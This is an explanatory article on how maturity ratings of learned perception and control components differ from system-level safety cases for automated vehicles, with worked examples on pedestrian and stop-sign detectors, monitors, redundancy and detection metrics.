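# Component Ratings and System-Level Safety Claims for Learned Perception and Control

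## What is being judged: a learned component and the system around it

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In automated vehicles, drones and mobile robots, the learned components that matter most for safety either perceive (a pedestrian detector marks the people in a camera image) or control (a driving policy turns sensor readings into steering and braking). Someone deciding whether such a component is fit for a machine that can injure people can make two different statements about it. One is a rating on a maturity scale, a table of graded levels against which an assessor compares the model's evidence and development. The other is a claim that a system containing the component is acceptably safe in a particular vehicle, under stated conditions, with certain safeguards in place. A high rating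 does not establish the safety claim, because many other parts of the system lie between a detector's output and an accident.

### From the camera to the brakes

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces such a cycle in a car approaching a stop sign. A camera produces a stream of frames, each containing over six million numbers at ordinary HD resolution. A pre-processing step evens out the light, removes sensor noise and shrinks the image. The learned detector then draws a box around each object and labels it ("car", or a particular traffic sign). Its output goes to an object database, usually called the tracker, which combines it with information from other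 sensors, follows each object over time and estimates its position and path. The tracker has limited room, so it merges some objects and discards others. A decision component, or planner, uses the resulting picture of the road to select a manoeuvre, and the actuators (brakes, accelerator, steering) carry it out.

An error by the detector does not necessarily cause an error by the car. The camera captures many frames of the same stop sign, so missing the sign in one frame may have no effect on what the planner does. The car can also make an error when the detector recognises a sign correctly but places it wrongly. For example, a sign meant only for traffic leaving a motorway may appear to apply to the main carriageway, causing the car to stop abruptly in front of the vehicles behind it. Paterson and colleagues point out that how likely each kind of failure is, and how much it matters, depends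 on the vehicle and where it drives.

The path is also a loop, because once the car brakes, the camera records a different scene than it would have if the car had kept going. Tests differ in whether they include this effect. In an open-loop test, engineers run the component on recorded inputs, and its outputs don't affect later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move a real or simulated vehicle, which changes the later inputs. A detector that finds a pedestrian half a second late loses score on a few frames in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the car has also travelled further by then, so the planner has less room to brake.

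Better training reduces these errors but does not remove them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several causes: distant objects and bad weather make the image itself ambiguous, training data has gaps and labelling mistakes, and statistical learning favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. Models also learn accidental patterns, as when a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The report concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that the surrounding system must be designed to allow for its errors.

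### Monitors, fallbacks and second channels

Designers allow for the detector's errors by adding parts around it. One such part is a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the component, its inputs or the whole system during operation, and raises an alarm or intervenes when it finds a problem. It might compare the detector's output with a map, or test whether the image is too dark to trust.

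Many monitors check whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system's designers built it to work in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses a definition from the engineering society SAE that includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A motorway system's ODD might be divided roads in daylight and dry weather.

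A monitor needs a fallback to trigger when the system cannot rely on the component. The fallback may be to brake, hand over to a person or switch to a simpler controller. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle detects when its operating conditions no longer hold, and that it then returns control to a human driver or reaches a "minimum risk condition" (stopping at the roadside, for instance).

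Monitor coverage is the share of the component's hazardous failures that the monitor and its intervention together stop from becoming accidents. Suppose a detector would fail dangerously 100 times. The monitor raises the alarm in 90 of those cases, but 20 of the alarms come too late for the brakes to help. The monitor's detection rate is 90%, but its coverage is 70%. The monitor may also contain learned parts. The National Academies report gives the example of a domain check that uses computer vision to look for fog. If the vision model misses fog, the vehicle may keep driving in conditions it was not designed for.

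Another safeguard is a second sensing channel, such as a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) with its own processing, which can stop the vehicle even if the camera's detector finds nothing. The benefit depends on the two channels failing at different times. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes two supposedly separate channels fail together. Dense fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at once, and so can a fault in a shared power supply.

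If a safeguard works, a designer can reasonably require less of the detector or estimate a lower risk. This reduction is called mitigation credit, and an assessor grants it because a monitor, fallback or redundant channel exists. Much of the disagreement over learned components is about how much credit to grant and on what evidence.

### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction without stopping. A missed detection is only a possible cause of a hazard. The engineers estimate how likely and how severe each hazard would be, work out mitigations and write safety requirements. These are the conditions that the system or one of its parts must meet to keep the risk acceptable. In Paterson and colleagues' example, one requirement is that the detector correctly detect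 and locate any stop sign on the vehicle's planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. Those figures follow from the vehicle's speed, its braking and how its planner uses successive frames, so the same detector would have to meet a stricter requirement in a vehicle with weaker brakes.

A safety case brings this work together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The nuclear, rail, aerospace and defence industries used safety cases long before machine learning. Paterson and colleagues stress that every safety case has explicit assumptions and a defined scope, and that its arguments hold only within that scope and while those assumptions are true.

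Engineers commonly draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard for goal-and-evidence diagrams. The top element is a goal, which states a claim, such as that the detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. A strategy beneath it explains how the argument divides the claim into smaller ones, and the division continues until each branch ends in a "solution", which is a piece of evidence such as a set of test results. Context elements beside the goals might point to the description of the vehicle or its operating domain, and other elements record assumptions and justifications. One assumption in Paterson and colleagues' pattern is that earlier safety work on the vehicle identified the right requirements for the component. If it did not, even flawless test results support the wrong claim.

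Much of the argument depends on the side elements, which are easy to overlook. When a manufacturer moves a detector to another vehicle, the test results may stay the same while the context changes, and every goal that relies on that context needs a new argument.

### Where the two approaches come from

Maturity scales grew out of attempts to grade software development and, later, computer simulation. Work on the Capability Maturity Model for software began in 1987. Oil & Gas Journal's *Carnegie Mellon’s capability maturity model* (2007) describes the lowest of its five levels as an ad hoc and occasionally chaotic process. NASA developed a nine-level scale of technology readiness at about the same time. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, reviewed these schemes and proposed a scale for simulations of engineered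 systems. NASA wanted a scale for simulations because of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. After foam struck the shuttle at launch, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues recount in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that the foam was 400 times larger than anything in the range over which Crater had been validated. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-protection tile was thick, but the engineers judged the prediction too pessimistic. In July 2008, NASA issued a standard intended to make the credibility of simulation results clear to the people who act on them. The latest revision of the accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026) includes guidance on applying the standard to AI models. When they proposed their scale, Oberkampf and colleagues stated that it does not assess whether the predictions, or the engineered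 system itself, satisfy the requirements of the application.

The system-context approach begins with those requirements. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a staged method for building a safety case for a learned component from the hazards of the system that will contain it. The University of York released it as guidance in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues describe it in their journal article. Its central premise is that "safety is inherently context-sensitive", so a claim about a component has no meaning apart from its role, its environment and the hazards present. AMLAS covers only the component, and Paterson and colleagues advise combining it with methods that cover the wider system. UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories (2020) first issued in April 2020, requires a safety case for the whole "item". UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*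 (2023) uses that word rather than "system" because safety may also depend on infrastructure, services and support processes outside the vehicle. UL notes that the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to argue for both.

Regulators have moved in the same direction. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety-case approach. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March, said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs. From January 2027, when the rules take effect, manufacturers seeking approval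 under them will need a system-level argument whatever rating their components hold.

### One detector in two vehicles

An invented example shows the difference. A supplier sells the same pedestrian detector, with the same weights, test results and development records, to two manufacturers. One installs it in a shuttle that runs at 20 km/h and has a lidar that stops it for any solid object in its lane. The other installs it in a car that travels at 60 km/h and has no second sensor. The detector processes ten frames a second and finds pedestrians up to 50 metres away.

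A vehicle travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the two vehicles compare as follows.

| | Shuttle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and maturity rating | identical | identical |
| Speed | 20 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Distance needed to stop | about 7 m | about 43 m |
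| Time left to detect a pedestrian first seen at 50 m | 7.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Frames in that time | about 78 | about 4 |
| Second sensing channel | lidar | none |

The shuttle's detector can miss a pedestrian for several seconds and the vehicle will still stop in time. In the car, four or five missed frames in a row are enough for a collision. Such runs are plausible because consecutive frames look alike, and whatever hides a person in one tends to hide them in the next. An average miss rate per frame, the kind of figure that would support a rating, does not distinguish scattered misses from runs.

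The lidar widens the gap by an uncertain amount. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian throughout the approach once in 1,000 encounters, and the lidar once in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both miss once in 100,000 encounters, and the manufacturer could claim mitigation credit of a factor of 100. But if a tenth of the detector's misses happen in fog that also blinds the lidar, both miss about once in 9,000 encounters, and most of the credit is gone even though the detector is the same.

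A slower vehicle is not necessarily safer, because it may operate where there are more hazards. ASAM, an automotive standards association, contrasts low-speed shuttles, whose domain may include urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that may be limited to a divided four-lane road in dry conditions. A shuttle on a busy street could meet more pedestrians in a morning than a motorway car does in a year, which would offset some of the safety benefit of its lower speed. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about humanoid robots. One in a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, but the hazards and mitigations differ.

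So the shuttle's manufacturer might have a sound safety case while the car's manufacturer has none, even though both files contain the same rating. This raises two questions for anyone who writes or judges either kind of statement. Which failures appear only at system level and can't be found by examining the component alone? And how much do monitors, fallbacks and redundancy count under each approach?

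## Rating the component on its own

To rate a component, an assessor gathers its test reports, code, data records and review minutes, then assigns the level that this evidence supports. Four published scales show how much this procedure varies. The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) of Oberkampf and colleagues and NASA-STD-7009B, the current version of NASA's standard, apply to simulations of physical systems. Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) and a maturity framework from the travel company Booking.com apply to machine learning.

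All four grade a particular piece of technology, but some older frameworks grade an organisation. For example, *Characterizing machine learning process* (Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) grades how well a company builds and manages its models in general, so a buyer learns little from the grade about any one detector.

### Two scales for simulations

A PCMM table has six rows, covering the geometry in the model, the physics in it, the correctness of the code, the numerical error in its solutions, comparison with experiments (validation), and the treatment of uncertainty. Each row is rated at a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the evidence is little more than the modeller's own judgement. At level 3, it is detailed, and independent reviewers have checked essentially all of it. Oberkampf and colleagues consider level 0 suitable for early scoping studies and level 3 suitable for certifying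 a system based mainly on simulation.

People who know a row's subject well should score it. Evidence earns a full level only if it meets every description at that level and all lower levels, though assessors may give a fraction such as 1.5 for partly reaching level 2. They score the code and numerical-error rows first, because the validation and uncertainty scores can be at most two levels above the lower of those first two scores. A match between simulation and experiment proves little if the simulation contains numerical errors of unknown size. In Oberkampf and colleagues' example, the six scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Since the numerical-error row is at 0, even excellent experiments could not have raised validation above 2.

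The project's managers set the level they need in each row only after the scoring. In the example they need 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the uncertainty row is three levels short. Oberkampf and colleagues separate the two steps because requirements change with budgets, schedules and how much risk the decision-maker will accept, and because they expect scores to be more objective when the assessor ignores the target.

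The scores measure how thoroughly engineers have examined a model, not how accurate it is. If analysts discover that the strength of a component's welds varies a lot and add this variation to their calculations, the uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1, but the predictions are exactly as accurate as before. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users often mistake such a rise for a gain in accuracy. They also advise strongly against averaging the rows, which they compare to calculating a chain's strength from the average strength of its links. They suggest always giving the lowest, average and highest scores together, because managers tend to want a single figure anyway. In their example of a system with four subsystems, these scores are 0.0, 1.1 and 2.0.

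PCMM is poorly suited to a pedestrian detector. A neural network gets level 0 in the physics row however well it performs, because it consists entirely of statistical fits to data. The higher levels of the code row require tests of how numerical solutions of equations converge, and those tests have no obvious counterpart in a detector. An assessor could borrow the layout and the scoring rules but would have to rewrite several rows.

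NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements and, since its latest revision, divides the rating into two parts. The capability assessment covers the model as its developers built it and has five factors: data pedigree, verification, validation, technical review and process management. The results assessment covers a particular use of the model and has six: use assessment, input pedigree, uncertainty, robustness of the results, technical review and process management. ESRD, a simulation software vendor, says that both assessments run from 0 to 4 and that analysts usually show them as spider charts. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, level 0 means the evidence is insufficient, and level 4 for validation means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system. Analysts also assess criticality, based on how serious the consequences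 of a decision are and how much the simulation influences the decision.

This division separates what engineers can establish once about a model from what they must judge again for each use. But it assumes that an analyst runs the model and passes the results to a decision-maker. A detector in a moving car produces ten sets of results a second, and nobody can check the pedigree of each input. An assessor would have to treat a whole operating domain as one "use", which is a much broader judgement than approving a single analysis.

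### Two scales for machine learning

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the readiness levels that NASA uses for spacecraft technology. The resulting framework, MLTRL, has ten levels, and a project moves up by passing a review at the end of each. A "TRL Card" records the data sources, assumptions, known biases and edge cases so that people outside the development team can see them.

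Levels 0 to 2 are research, from a first idea to a proof of principle in a simulated testbed. At level 3 the team writes cleaner code with tests. At level 4 it must show that the model works on real data from a possible application. By level 5 it has a "capability", meaning something a larger product can use, such as depth images from a mobile robot's cameras. Level 6 brings the code up to product standard, and level 7 integrates it into an existing production system. At level 8 the team shows that the final form works under the expected conditions, partly by running it in shadow mode, where it processes live data but nothing acts on its output. Level 9 is deployment, when engineers monitor the data and the model's performance for changes.

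The review panel grows from the head of the research team alone at level 0 to a group representing everyone with a stake in the product by level 8. A team that starts with an existing object detector can enter at level 3, but it cannot skip any level after that. Lavin and colleagues complain that industry teams usually tune a pretrained model on new data and go straight to deployment, which leaves out levels 5 to 7.

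Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe the scale that Booking.com applies to the hundreds of machine learning systems it runs. The assessor rates the model together with its application and the engineering needed to run it, and checks 25 attributes ranging from accuracy to ownership. An attribute has a gap of 0 if the system meets the full requirement, 1 if it meets only a minimal one, and 2 if it meets neither. The quality score is then

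*Q* = 100 × (1 − *G* / 50),

where *G* is the sum of the gaps and 50 is the largest possible sum. Each point of gap therefore costs two points out of 100.

A system also has a maturity level from 1 to 5, based on which requirements it meets. The company requires level 1 for a proof of concept, level 3 for an ordinary production system and level 5 for a critical one. A system is critical if it handles more requests than about two-thirds of the company's other systems, has more than four teams or products that depend on it, brings in over 1% of yearly revenue, or has strategic importance. These criteria do not include the possibility of injury. Castelli and colleagues recommend their levels for large organisations without safety-critical applications, and suggest that others might choose stricter ones.

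The score can hide missing safeguards that the maturity level reveals. One attribute is monitoring, and another, operability, includes whether staff can disable the system or go back to an earlier version. Suppose a system meets every requirement except that nobody monitors it and nobody can switch it off. Its gaps are 2 for monitoring and 1 for operability, so it scores 94 out of 100, and someone who sees only the score would probably think the system was in excellent shape. But the system can't reach level 3, which requires some monitoring and an off switch.

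### How far the scales look beyond the model

The table sets out what each scale covers.

| Scale | Unit rated | Rows and levels | How intended use enters | Monitor, fallback or redundant channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMM | a simulation effort aimed at an application | six rows, levels 0–3 | determines which evidence is relevant; managers set required levels afterwards | no row |
| NASA-STD-7009B | a model or simulation, and its results in a particular use | five capability factors and six results factors, levels 0–4 | through the use assessment and the criticality assessment | no factor of that name |
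| MLTRL | a model, data pipeline, software module or combination of them | one level from 0 to 9, with a review at each | through real data at level 4, product requirements from level 5 and integration at level 7 | monitoring of data and performance at level 9; no level for a fallback or redundant channel |
| Booking.com framework | a model with its application and supporting engineering | 25 attributes, a score from 0 to 100 and levels 1–5 | business criticality determines the required level | rows for monitoring and for disabling or reverting; none for redundancy |

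Such scales don't always rate a model in isolation, though they are often criticised for doing so. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue et al., 2026) makes this criticism of PCMM and the NASA standard, and adds that credible parts do not guarantee a credible assembly. But to reach level 3 for validation in PCMM, engineers need experiments under conditions directly relevant to the application, so the same simulation can earn different scores for different purposes. MLTRL goes further. From level 7 upwards, a team needs a production system to put the model into, and the level 7 tests must include critical scenarios from the actual use.

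A PCMM rating can still give little weight to intended use. Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, object that PCMM does not explicitly address whether test data apply to the target conditions. This is a serious matter in their field, nuclear safety, where engineers often have to rely on small-scale experiments. The objection is a little harsh, given the validation row's requirements at level 3, but the scale has no separate row for the applicability of data, and two assessors could easily disagree about what counts as "directly relevant".

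The charge is much stronger when it concerns the safety of the whole machine. PCMM deliberately doesn't assess that, and Oberkampf and colleagues point out that a model could be accurate while the system itself is "grossly lacking in performance, safety, or reliability". A project can compare its PCMM scores with required levels, but those are levels of evidence and don't show whether a car stops in time.

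MLTRL gives a whole system the lowest level among its parts. This rule is sensible for project management, because one unfinished part can hold up a product, but it gives strange results for safeguards. Suppose a shuttle's detector is at level 6, its planner at 7, its tracker at 8 and its lidar stopping function at 9. The shuttle is at level 6, and it stays there if the manufacturer removes the lidar, although it has lost its protection against a pedestrian the detector misses. If the lidar function is new and at level 4, fitting it lowers the shuttle from 6 to 4, even though it may prevent collisions. An extra part can never raise the system's level under this rule, so the mitigation credit for a redundant channel is zero at best.

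Lavin and colleagues also ask teams to calculate a risk for each requirement by multiplying the probability of failure by a value from 1 to 10. The formula has no term for the chance that something else catches the failure. An assessor could lower the probability by hand to allow for a monitor, but would need evidence from the vehicle to justify the new figure. More broadly, Lavin and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no principled and general way to trace how errors and uncertainties spread through a complex system of software, hardware, data and people.

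The monitoring in the two machine learning scales is mostly for maintenance. If a city's new streetlights change the images that a detector receives, drift monitoring can show engineers that the detector needs retraining. The off switch at Booking.com lets staff withdraw a faulty system. These measures work over hours or weeks, whereas a runtime monitor in a car has to act before the car reaches a pedestrian. MLTRL comes closest to a runtime safeguard at level 6, where Lavin and colleagues mention that some models are fit to deploy only in an advisory role within a set of fixed rules. They treat this as a deployment choice, and a model's level does not depend on how many dangerous errors the rules stop.

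### Rating a pedestrian detector

The supplier from the earlier example wants an MLTRL rating for its detector before selling it to the shuttle and car manufacturers. The supplier started with a published object-detection network, so the detector entered at level 3. The figures below are invented, and only some of each level's requirements are shown.

| Level | What the reviewers look for | Evidence in the supplier's file | Result |
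|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | well-organised code with tests; version control for models and data | unit and integration tests; version numbers for every model and dataset | pass |
| 4 | performance on real data from the application | 40,000 images from roads in three cities; the detector finds 97% of pedestrians by day and 90% at night | pass |
| 5 | a capability that others can use; draft product requirements | a documented interface; trials by engineers outside the research team; draft requirements | pass |
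| 6 | product-standard code; robustness to changes in the data | full test suite; trials on blurred and darkened images and with a second camera; ten frames a second on the intended chip | pass |
| 7 | integration into a production system; tests of critical scenarios | a fixed dataset for comparing versions, but no vehicle software | not yet |

The detector has passed the level 6 review, so the supplier can report level 6. A supplier now working on integration might also describe the same detector as "at level 7". Because the number alone is ambiguous, a buyer should ask which reviews the component has passed and read the TRL Card.

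The number also carries no minimum detection rate. Reviewers check the model against requirements that the project itself has written, so a detector that finds 80% of pedestrians at night could hold level 6 as well, if its supplier had set a lower target. The card should give the figures. Even with the card in hand, a vehicle safety engineer still could not tell:

- whether 90% at night is good enough for a vehicle with a given speed and braking distance
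- whether the missed 10% are scattered frames or the same people missed for seconds at a time
- how late or badly placed a detection can be before the tracker loses the person or the planner reacts wrongly
- whether the detector still works when hard braking tips the camera forward and changes its view
- whether a monitor would notice the misses early enough for a fallback to help
- whether the conditions that defeat the detector also defeat the lidar.

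The supplier could look for long runs of misses in its own data if it recorded video rather than only separate images. Everything else on the list requires at least a vehicle design. If the shuttle manufacturer completes the level 7 tests, it may be able to answer the question about the tracker and planner, and perhaps the one about braking. Shadow mode at level 8 is an open-loop test, in which the detector's output doesn't move the vehicle, so it would not settle the braking question.

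### The case for ratings

Rating a component takes little effort. At Booking.com, a program reads a central registry of model information once a month and works out the gaps. Only two of the 25 attributes, readability and modularity, still need a person to judge them. A rating does not require access to the model. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review of medical research, two reviewers independently rated each study on a version of the machine learning readiness levels, using only what the study reported. When they could not choose between two neighbouring levels from the report, they gave the lower one. Producing a safety case for every system in that review would not have been feasible.

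Because assessors ask the same questions about every model, managers can also compare the answers. At Booking.com, department heads receive monthly reports comparing their systems with the company average. Comparisons are less reliable when a score depends on opinion. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, describe PCMM as an expert elicitation tool, meaning a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. Lin and Dinh warn that PCMM's descriptive wording can lead to inconsistent criteria. Comparing across companies is harder still. Castelli and colleagues took some of their thresholds from the spread of results among Booking.com's own systems, so a system that passes there might fail elsewhere.

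The strongest argument, to my mind an easy one to underrate, is that ratings expose missing evidence.

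## Deriving the component's requirements from the system's hazards

The limit on missed pedestrians depends on the vehicle, so a component's rating can't set it, although the rating can expose missing evidence. AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a component's safety case, starts with the vehicle's safety requirements. Engineers decide which of these the component must help to meet (stage 1) and turn them into requirements they can test a model against (stage 2). They then prepare the data, train the model and verify it (stages 3 to 5), and check that the requirements still hold once the model runs in the vehicle (stage 6).

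The vehicle affects the argument mainly at stages 1, 2 and 6. Stages 3 to 5 treat the output of stage 2 as correct, so a mistake in translating the requirements can go undetected however good the data and testing are.

### How many missed signs are acceptable

In stage 1 of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), safety engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the whole system and from descriptions of the vehicle, its surroundings and the component's role. AMLAS specifies that the component's requirements should not depend on any machine learning technique or metric. They should state what the vehicle needs from whatever component performs the task, allowing for help from redundant components or a human.

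Paterson and colleagues work through this stage for their stop-sign detector. The hazard is a car that enters a junction without stopping. The engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They then use the frame rate and the way the planner combines successive detections to work out in how many frames the detector must get each sign right. They also work out the distance at which the car must recognise the sign, which depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

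This leads to three requirements:

- the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres
- the probability that it reports a stop sign on the route where none exists is below 1% in each frame
- it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

How safe a 95% detection rate is depends on how the misses are distributed. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. If we assume its camera takes 30 frames a second, it records about 173 frames on the way to the sign, and the detector may miss about nine of them. If the detector misses the first nine frames of every sign, the car recognises each sign about 4 metres late, which hardly matters. If it instead gets every frame right for nineteen signs and misses the twentieth sign completely, it still misses 5% of the frames, but the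 car drives straight through one junction in twenty.

The requirement's wording allows both cases. A detector that never detects one of the signs fails if the 95% applies to each sign separately, but passes if testers pool the frames from all the signs. If the engineers accept one missed sign in 10,000 miles and expect the car to meet two signs a mile, the car may miss only one sign in 20,000. A detector that misses one sign in twenty would meet the pooled requirement while missing a thousand times as many signs as the engineers accept.

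At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just meets the false-detection limit could report about 18 non-existent signs a minute. A planner might therefore brake only after three detections in a row. If false detections were independent, three in a row would occur about once in nine hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign stays in view for several seconds and looks much the same throughout, so a detector that mistakes it once will probably do so again in the following frames, and the car will brake.

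### Why a precision score is not enough

At stage 2 the engineers translate these requirements into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues replace all three with a single performance requirement, that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90.

To compute the score, testers first compare each box the detector draws with the correct box around the real sign. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio, intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds.

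The detector also attaches a confidence to each detection. If testers accept only confident detections, precision is usually high and recall low, and a more lenient cut-off does the opposite. Average precision summarises the whole range. It is the area under the graph of precision *p* against recall *r*:

AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

For a detector with several classes of object, testers take the mean over the classes. Some versions also average over several IoU cut-offs.

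Paterson and colleagues use this score because it combines recall, precision and accuracy of location, which correspond roughly to the three requirements. But a detector can score 0.90 and still violate any one of them.

If a detector finds 90% of the signs in the test frames with no false detections, and misses the rest at every cut-off, its average precision is 0.90, but the detector still falls short of the required 95%.

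A detector can have a high average precision and still exceed the limit on false detections. In a test set of 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, a detector might find 950 of the signs and report 50 signs in the empty frames, which gives a precision of 95%. If its precision is at least as high at every stricter cut-off, its average precision is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90. But it reports a false sign in 5% of the empty frames, five times the limit. If the test set had only 100 empty frames, the same error rate would produce five false detections and an even higher average precision.

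Position is harder still, because IoU measures overlap in the image and the requirement is in metres on the road. If the vehicle judges a sign's distance from the size of its box, a box that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall makes a sign at 80 metres appear to be at 73. The box has an IoU of 0.83, well above the cut-off, but the error is 7 metres and the limit is 1.2. The score is stricter than it needs to be for sideways errors. For a sign 75 cm wide, a box 30 cm too far to the left counts as a failure, although the vehicle could easily tolerate the error.

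Under AMLAS, the engineers have to justify in the safety case how they translated the vehicle requirements into model requirements. They must show that the model requirements are a valid development of the vehicle requirements and explain the difficulties in translating them. They must also identify any vehicle requirement that the model requirements don't fully cover, so that the system's safety engineers can deal with it elsewhere.

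Paterson and colleagues say that developers need to show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three requirements. They suggest calculating distances from the video in the development data and showing that an IoU below the threshold also violates the 1.2-metre limit. As written, this seems to be the wrong way round, because it would show that the threshold is no stricter than necessary. For safety, developers need to show that a detector with position errors above 1.2 metres would fall below the threshold, and the example of the slightly oversized box suggests that it might not.

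Evidence that the requirements are valid usually comes from expert review or simulation. In a simulation, engineers build a system that meets the model requirements and observe what it does in a set of scenarios. This could expose the problem of the twentieth sign, but only if they simulate a detector that barely meets the requirements and arrange its errors in the worst way allowed. If they scatter the misses at random, the car will stop at every sign.

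The single score also conflicts with the method's own advice. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. They add that errors differ in their consequences, since reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph. Paterson and colleagues agree that a single threshold is rarely enough and list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions. A simple improvement would be to keep the three requirements separate at model level and limit the number of consecutive missed frames.

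Another model requirement is robustness. The detector must reach 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. At stage 3, the developers must find or create data for every viable combination of the 1,728 possible. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

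### Connecting frames to crashes

Stage 2 requires engineers to justify the step from vehicle to model but doesn't provide an argument for it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes one. It criticises an earlier safety case template that gives two sample claims: a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate. The paper's own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), uses probabilities to connect the two.

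The connection runs through what they call hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a driving scenario and the sequences of perception errors that would make the vehicle behave dangerously in it. A car waiting to turn left, for example, might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle in enough frames to pull out in front of it. For each pattern, the engineers calculate an upper limit on the probability of a crash:

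*P*(crash) ≤ *E* × *M* × *C*

Here *E* is how often the scenario occurs, *M* is the probability that the errors occur during it, and *C* is the probability that those errors end in a crash. The engineers must also show that the pattern includes every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in that scenario. Adding up the limits for all the patterns, with an allowance for any that the hazard analysis missed, gives a limit for the component. The calculation assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

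Testers can't easily measure *M* directly, because a good detector rarely makes a dangerous sequence of errors. Salay and colleagues therefore split *M* by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and calculate the probability of such a sequence from the error rate in single frames.

Salay and colleagues work through the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h in a small city, in clear summer daylight. The car's lidar-based detector checks for other vehicles ten times a second, and its tracker retains a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using a physical model and simulations, they found that the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a collision was 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. The detector must therefore miss the stopped vehicle at least 14 times before a crash can happen.

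They then measured how often the detector missed a vehicle ahead, using a public dataset. The miss rate was 5.2% in 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% in 67 frames of crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, they raised these figures to 6.7% and 11%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in one approach is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Because most scenes aren't crowded, the overall figure is about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

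After multiplying by the frequency of the scenario, Salay and colleagues get a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash in each tenth of a second of driving. They assume one approach to a junction every 500 metres, so the limit allows one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. The true rate should be lower, because they also assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction and that 14 misses always end in a crash. Even so, the limit is too high to support a claim that the car is safe.

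The breakdown is more useful than the total. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit because 67 crowded frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate, even though the measured rate was slightly lower there. Collecting more crowded frames may therefore be the developers' easiest way to strengthen the claim, which they would not learn from an average precision score.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, because a detector that misses an odd-looking vehicle once is likely to keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never recognises, and each of these encounters ended in a crash, those vehicles alone would cause ten times as many crashes as the calculated limit allows.

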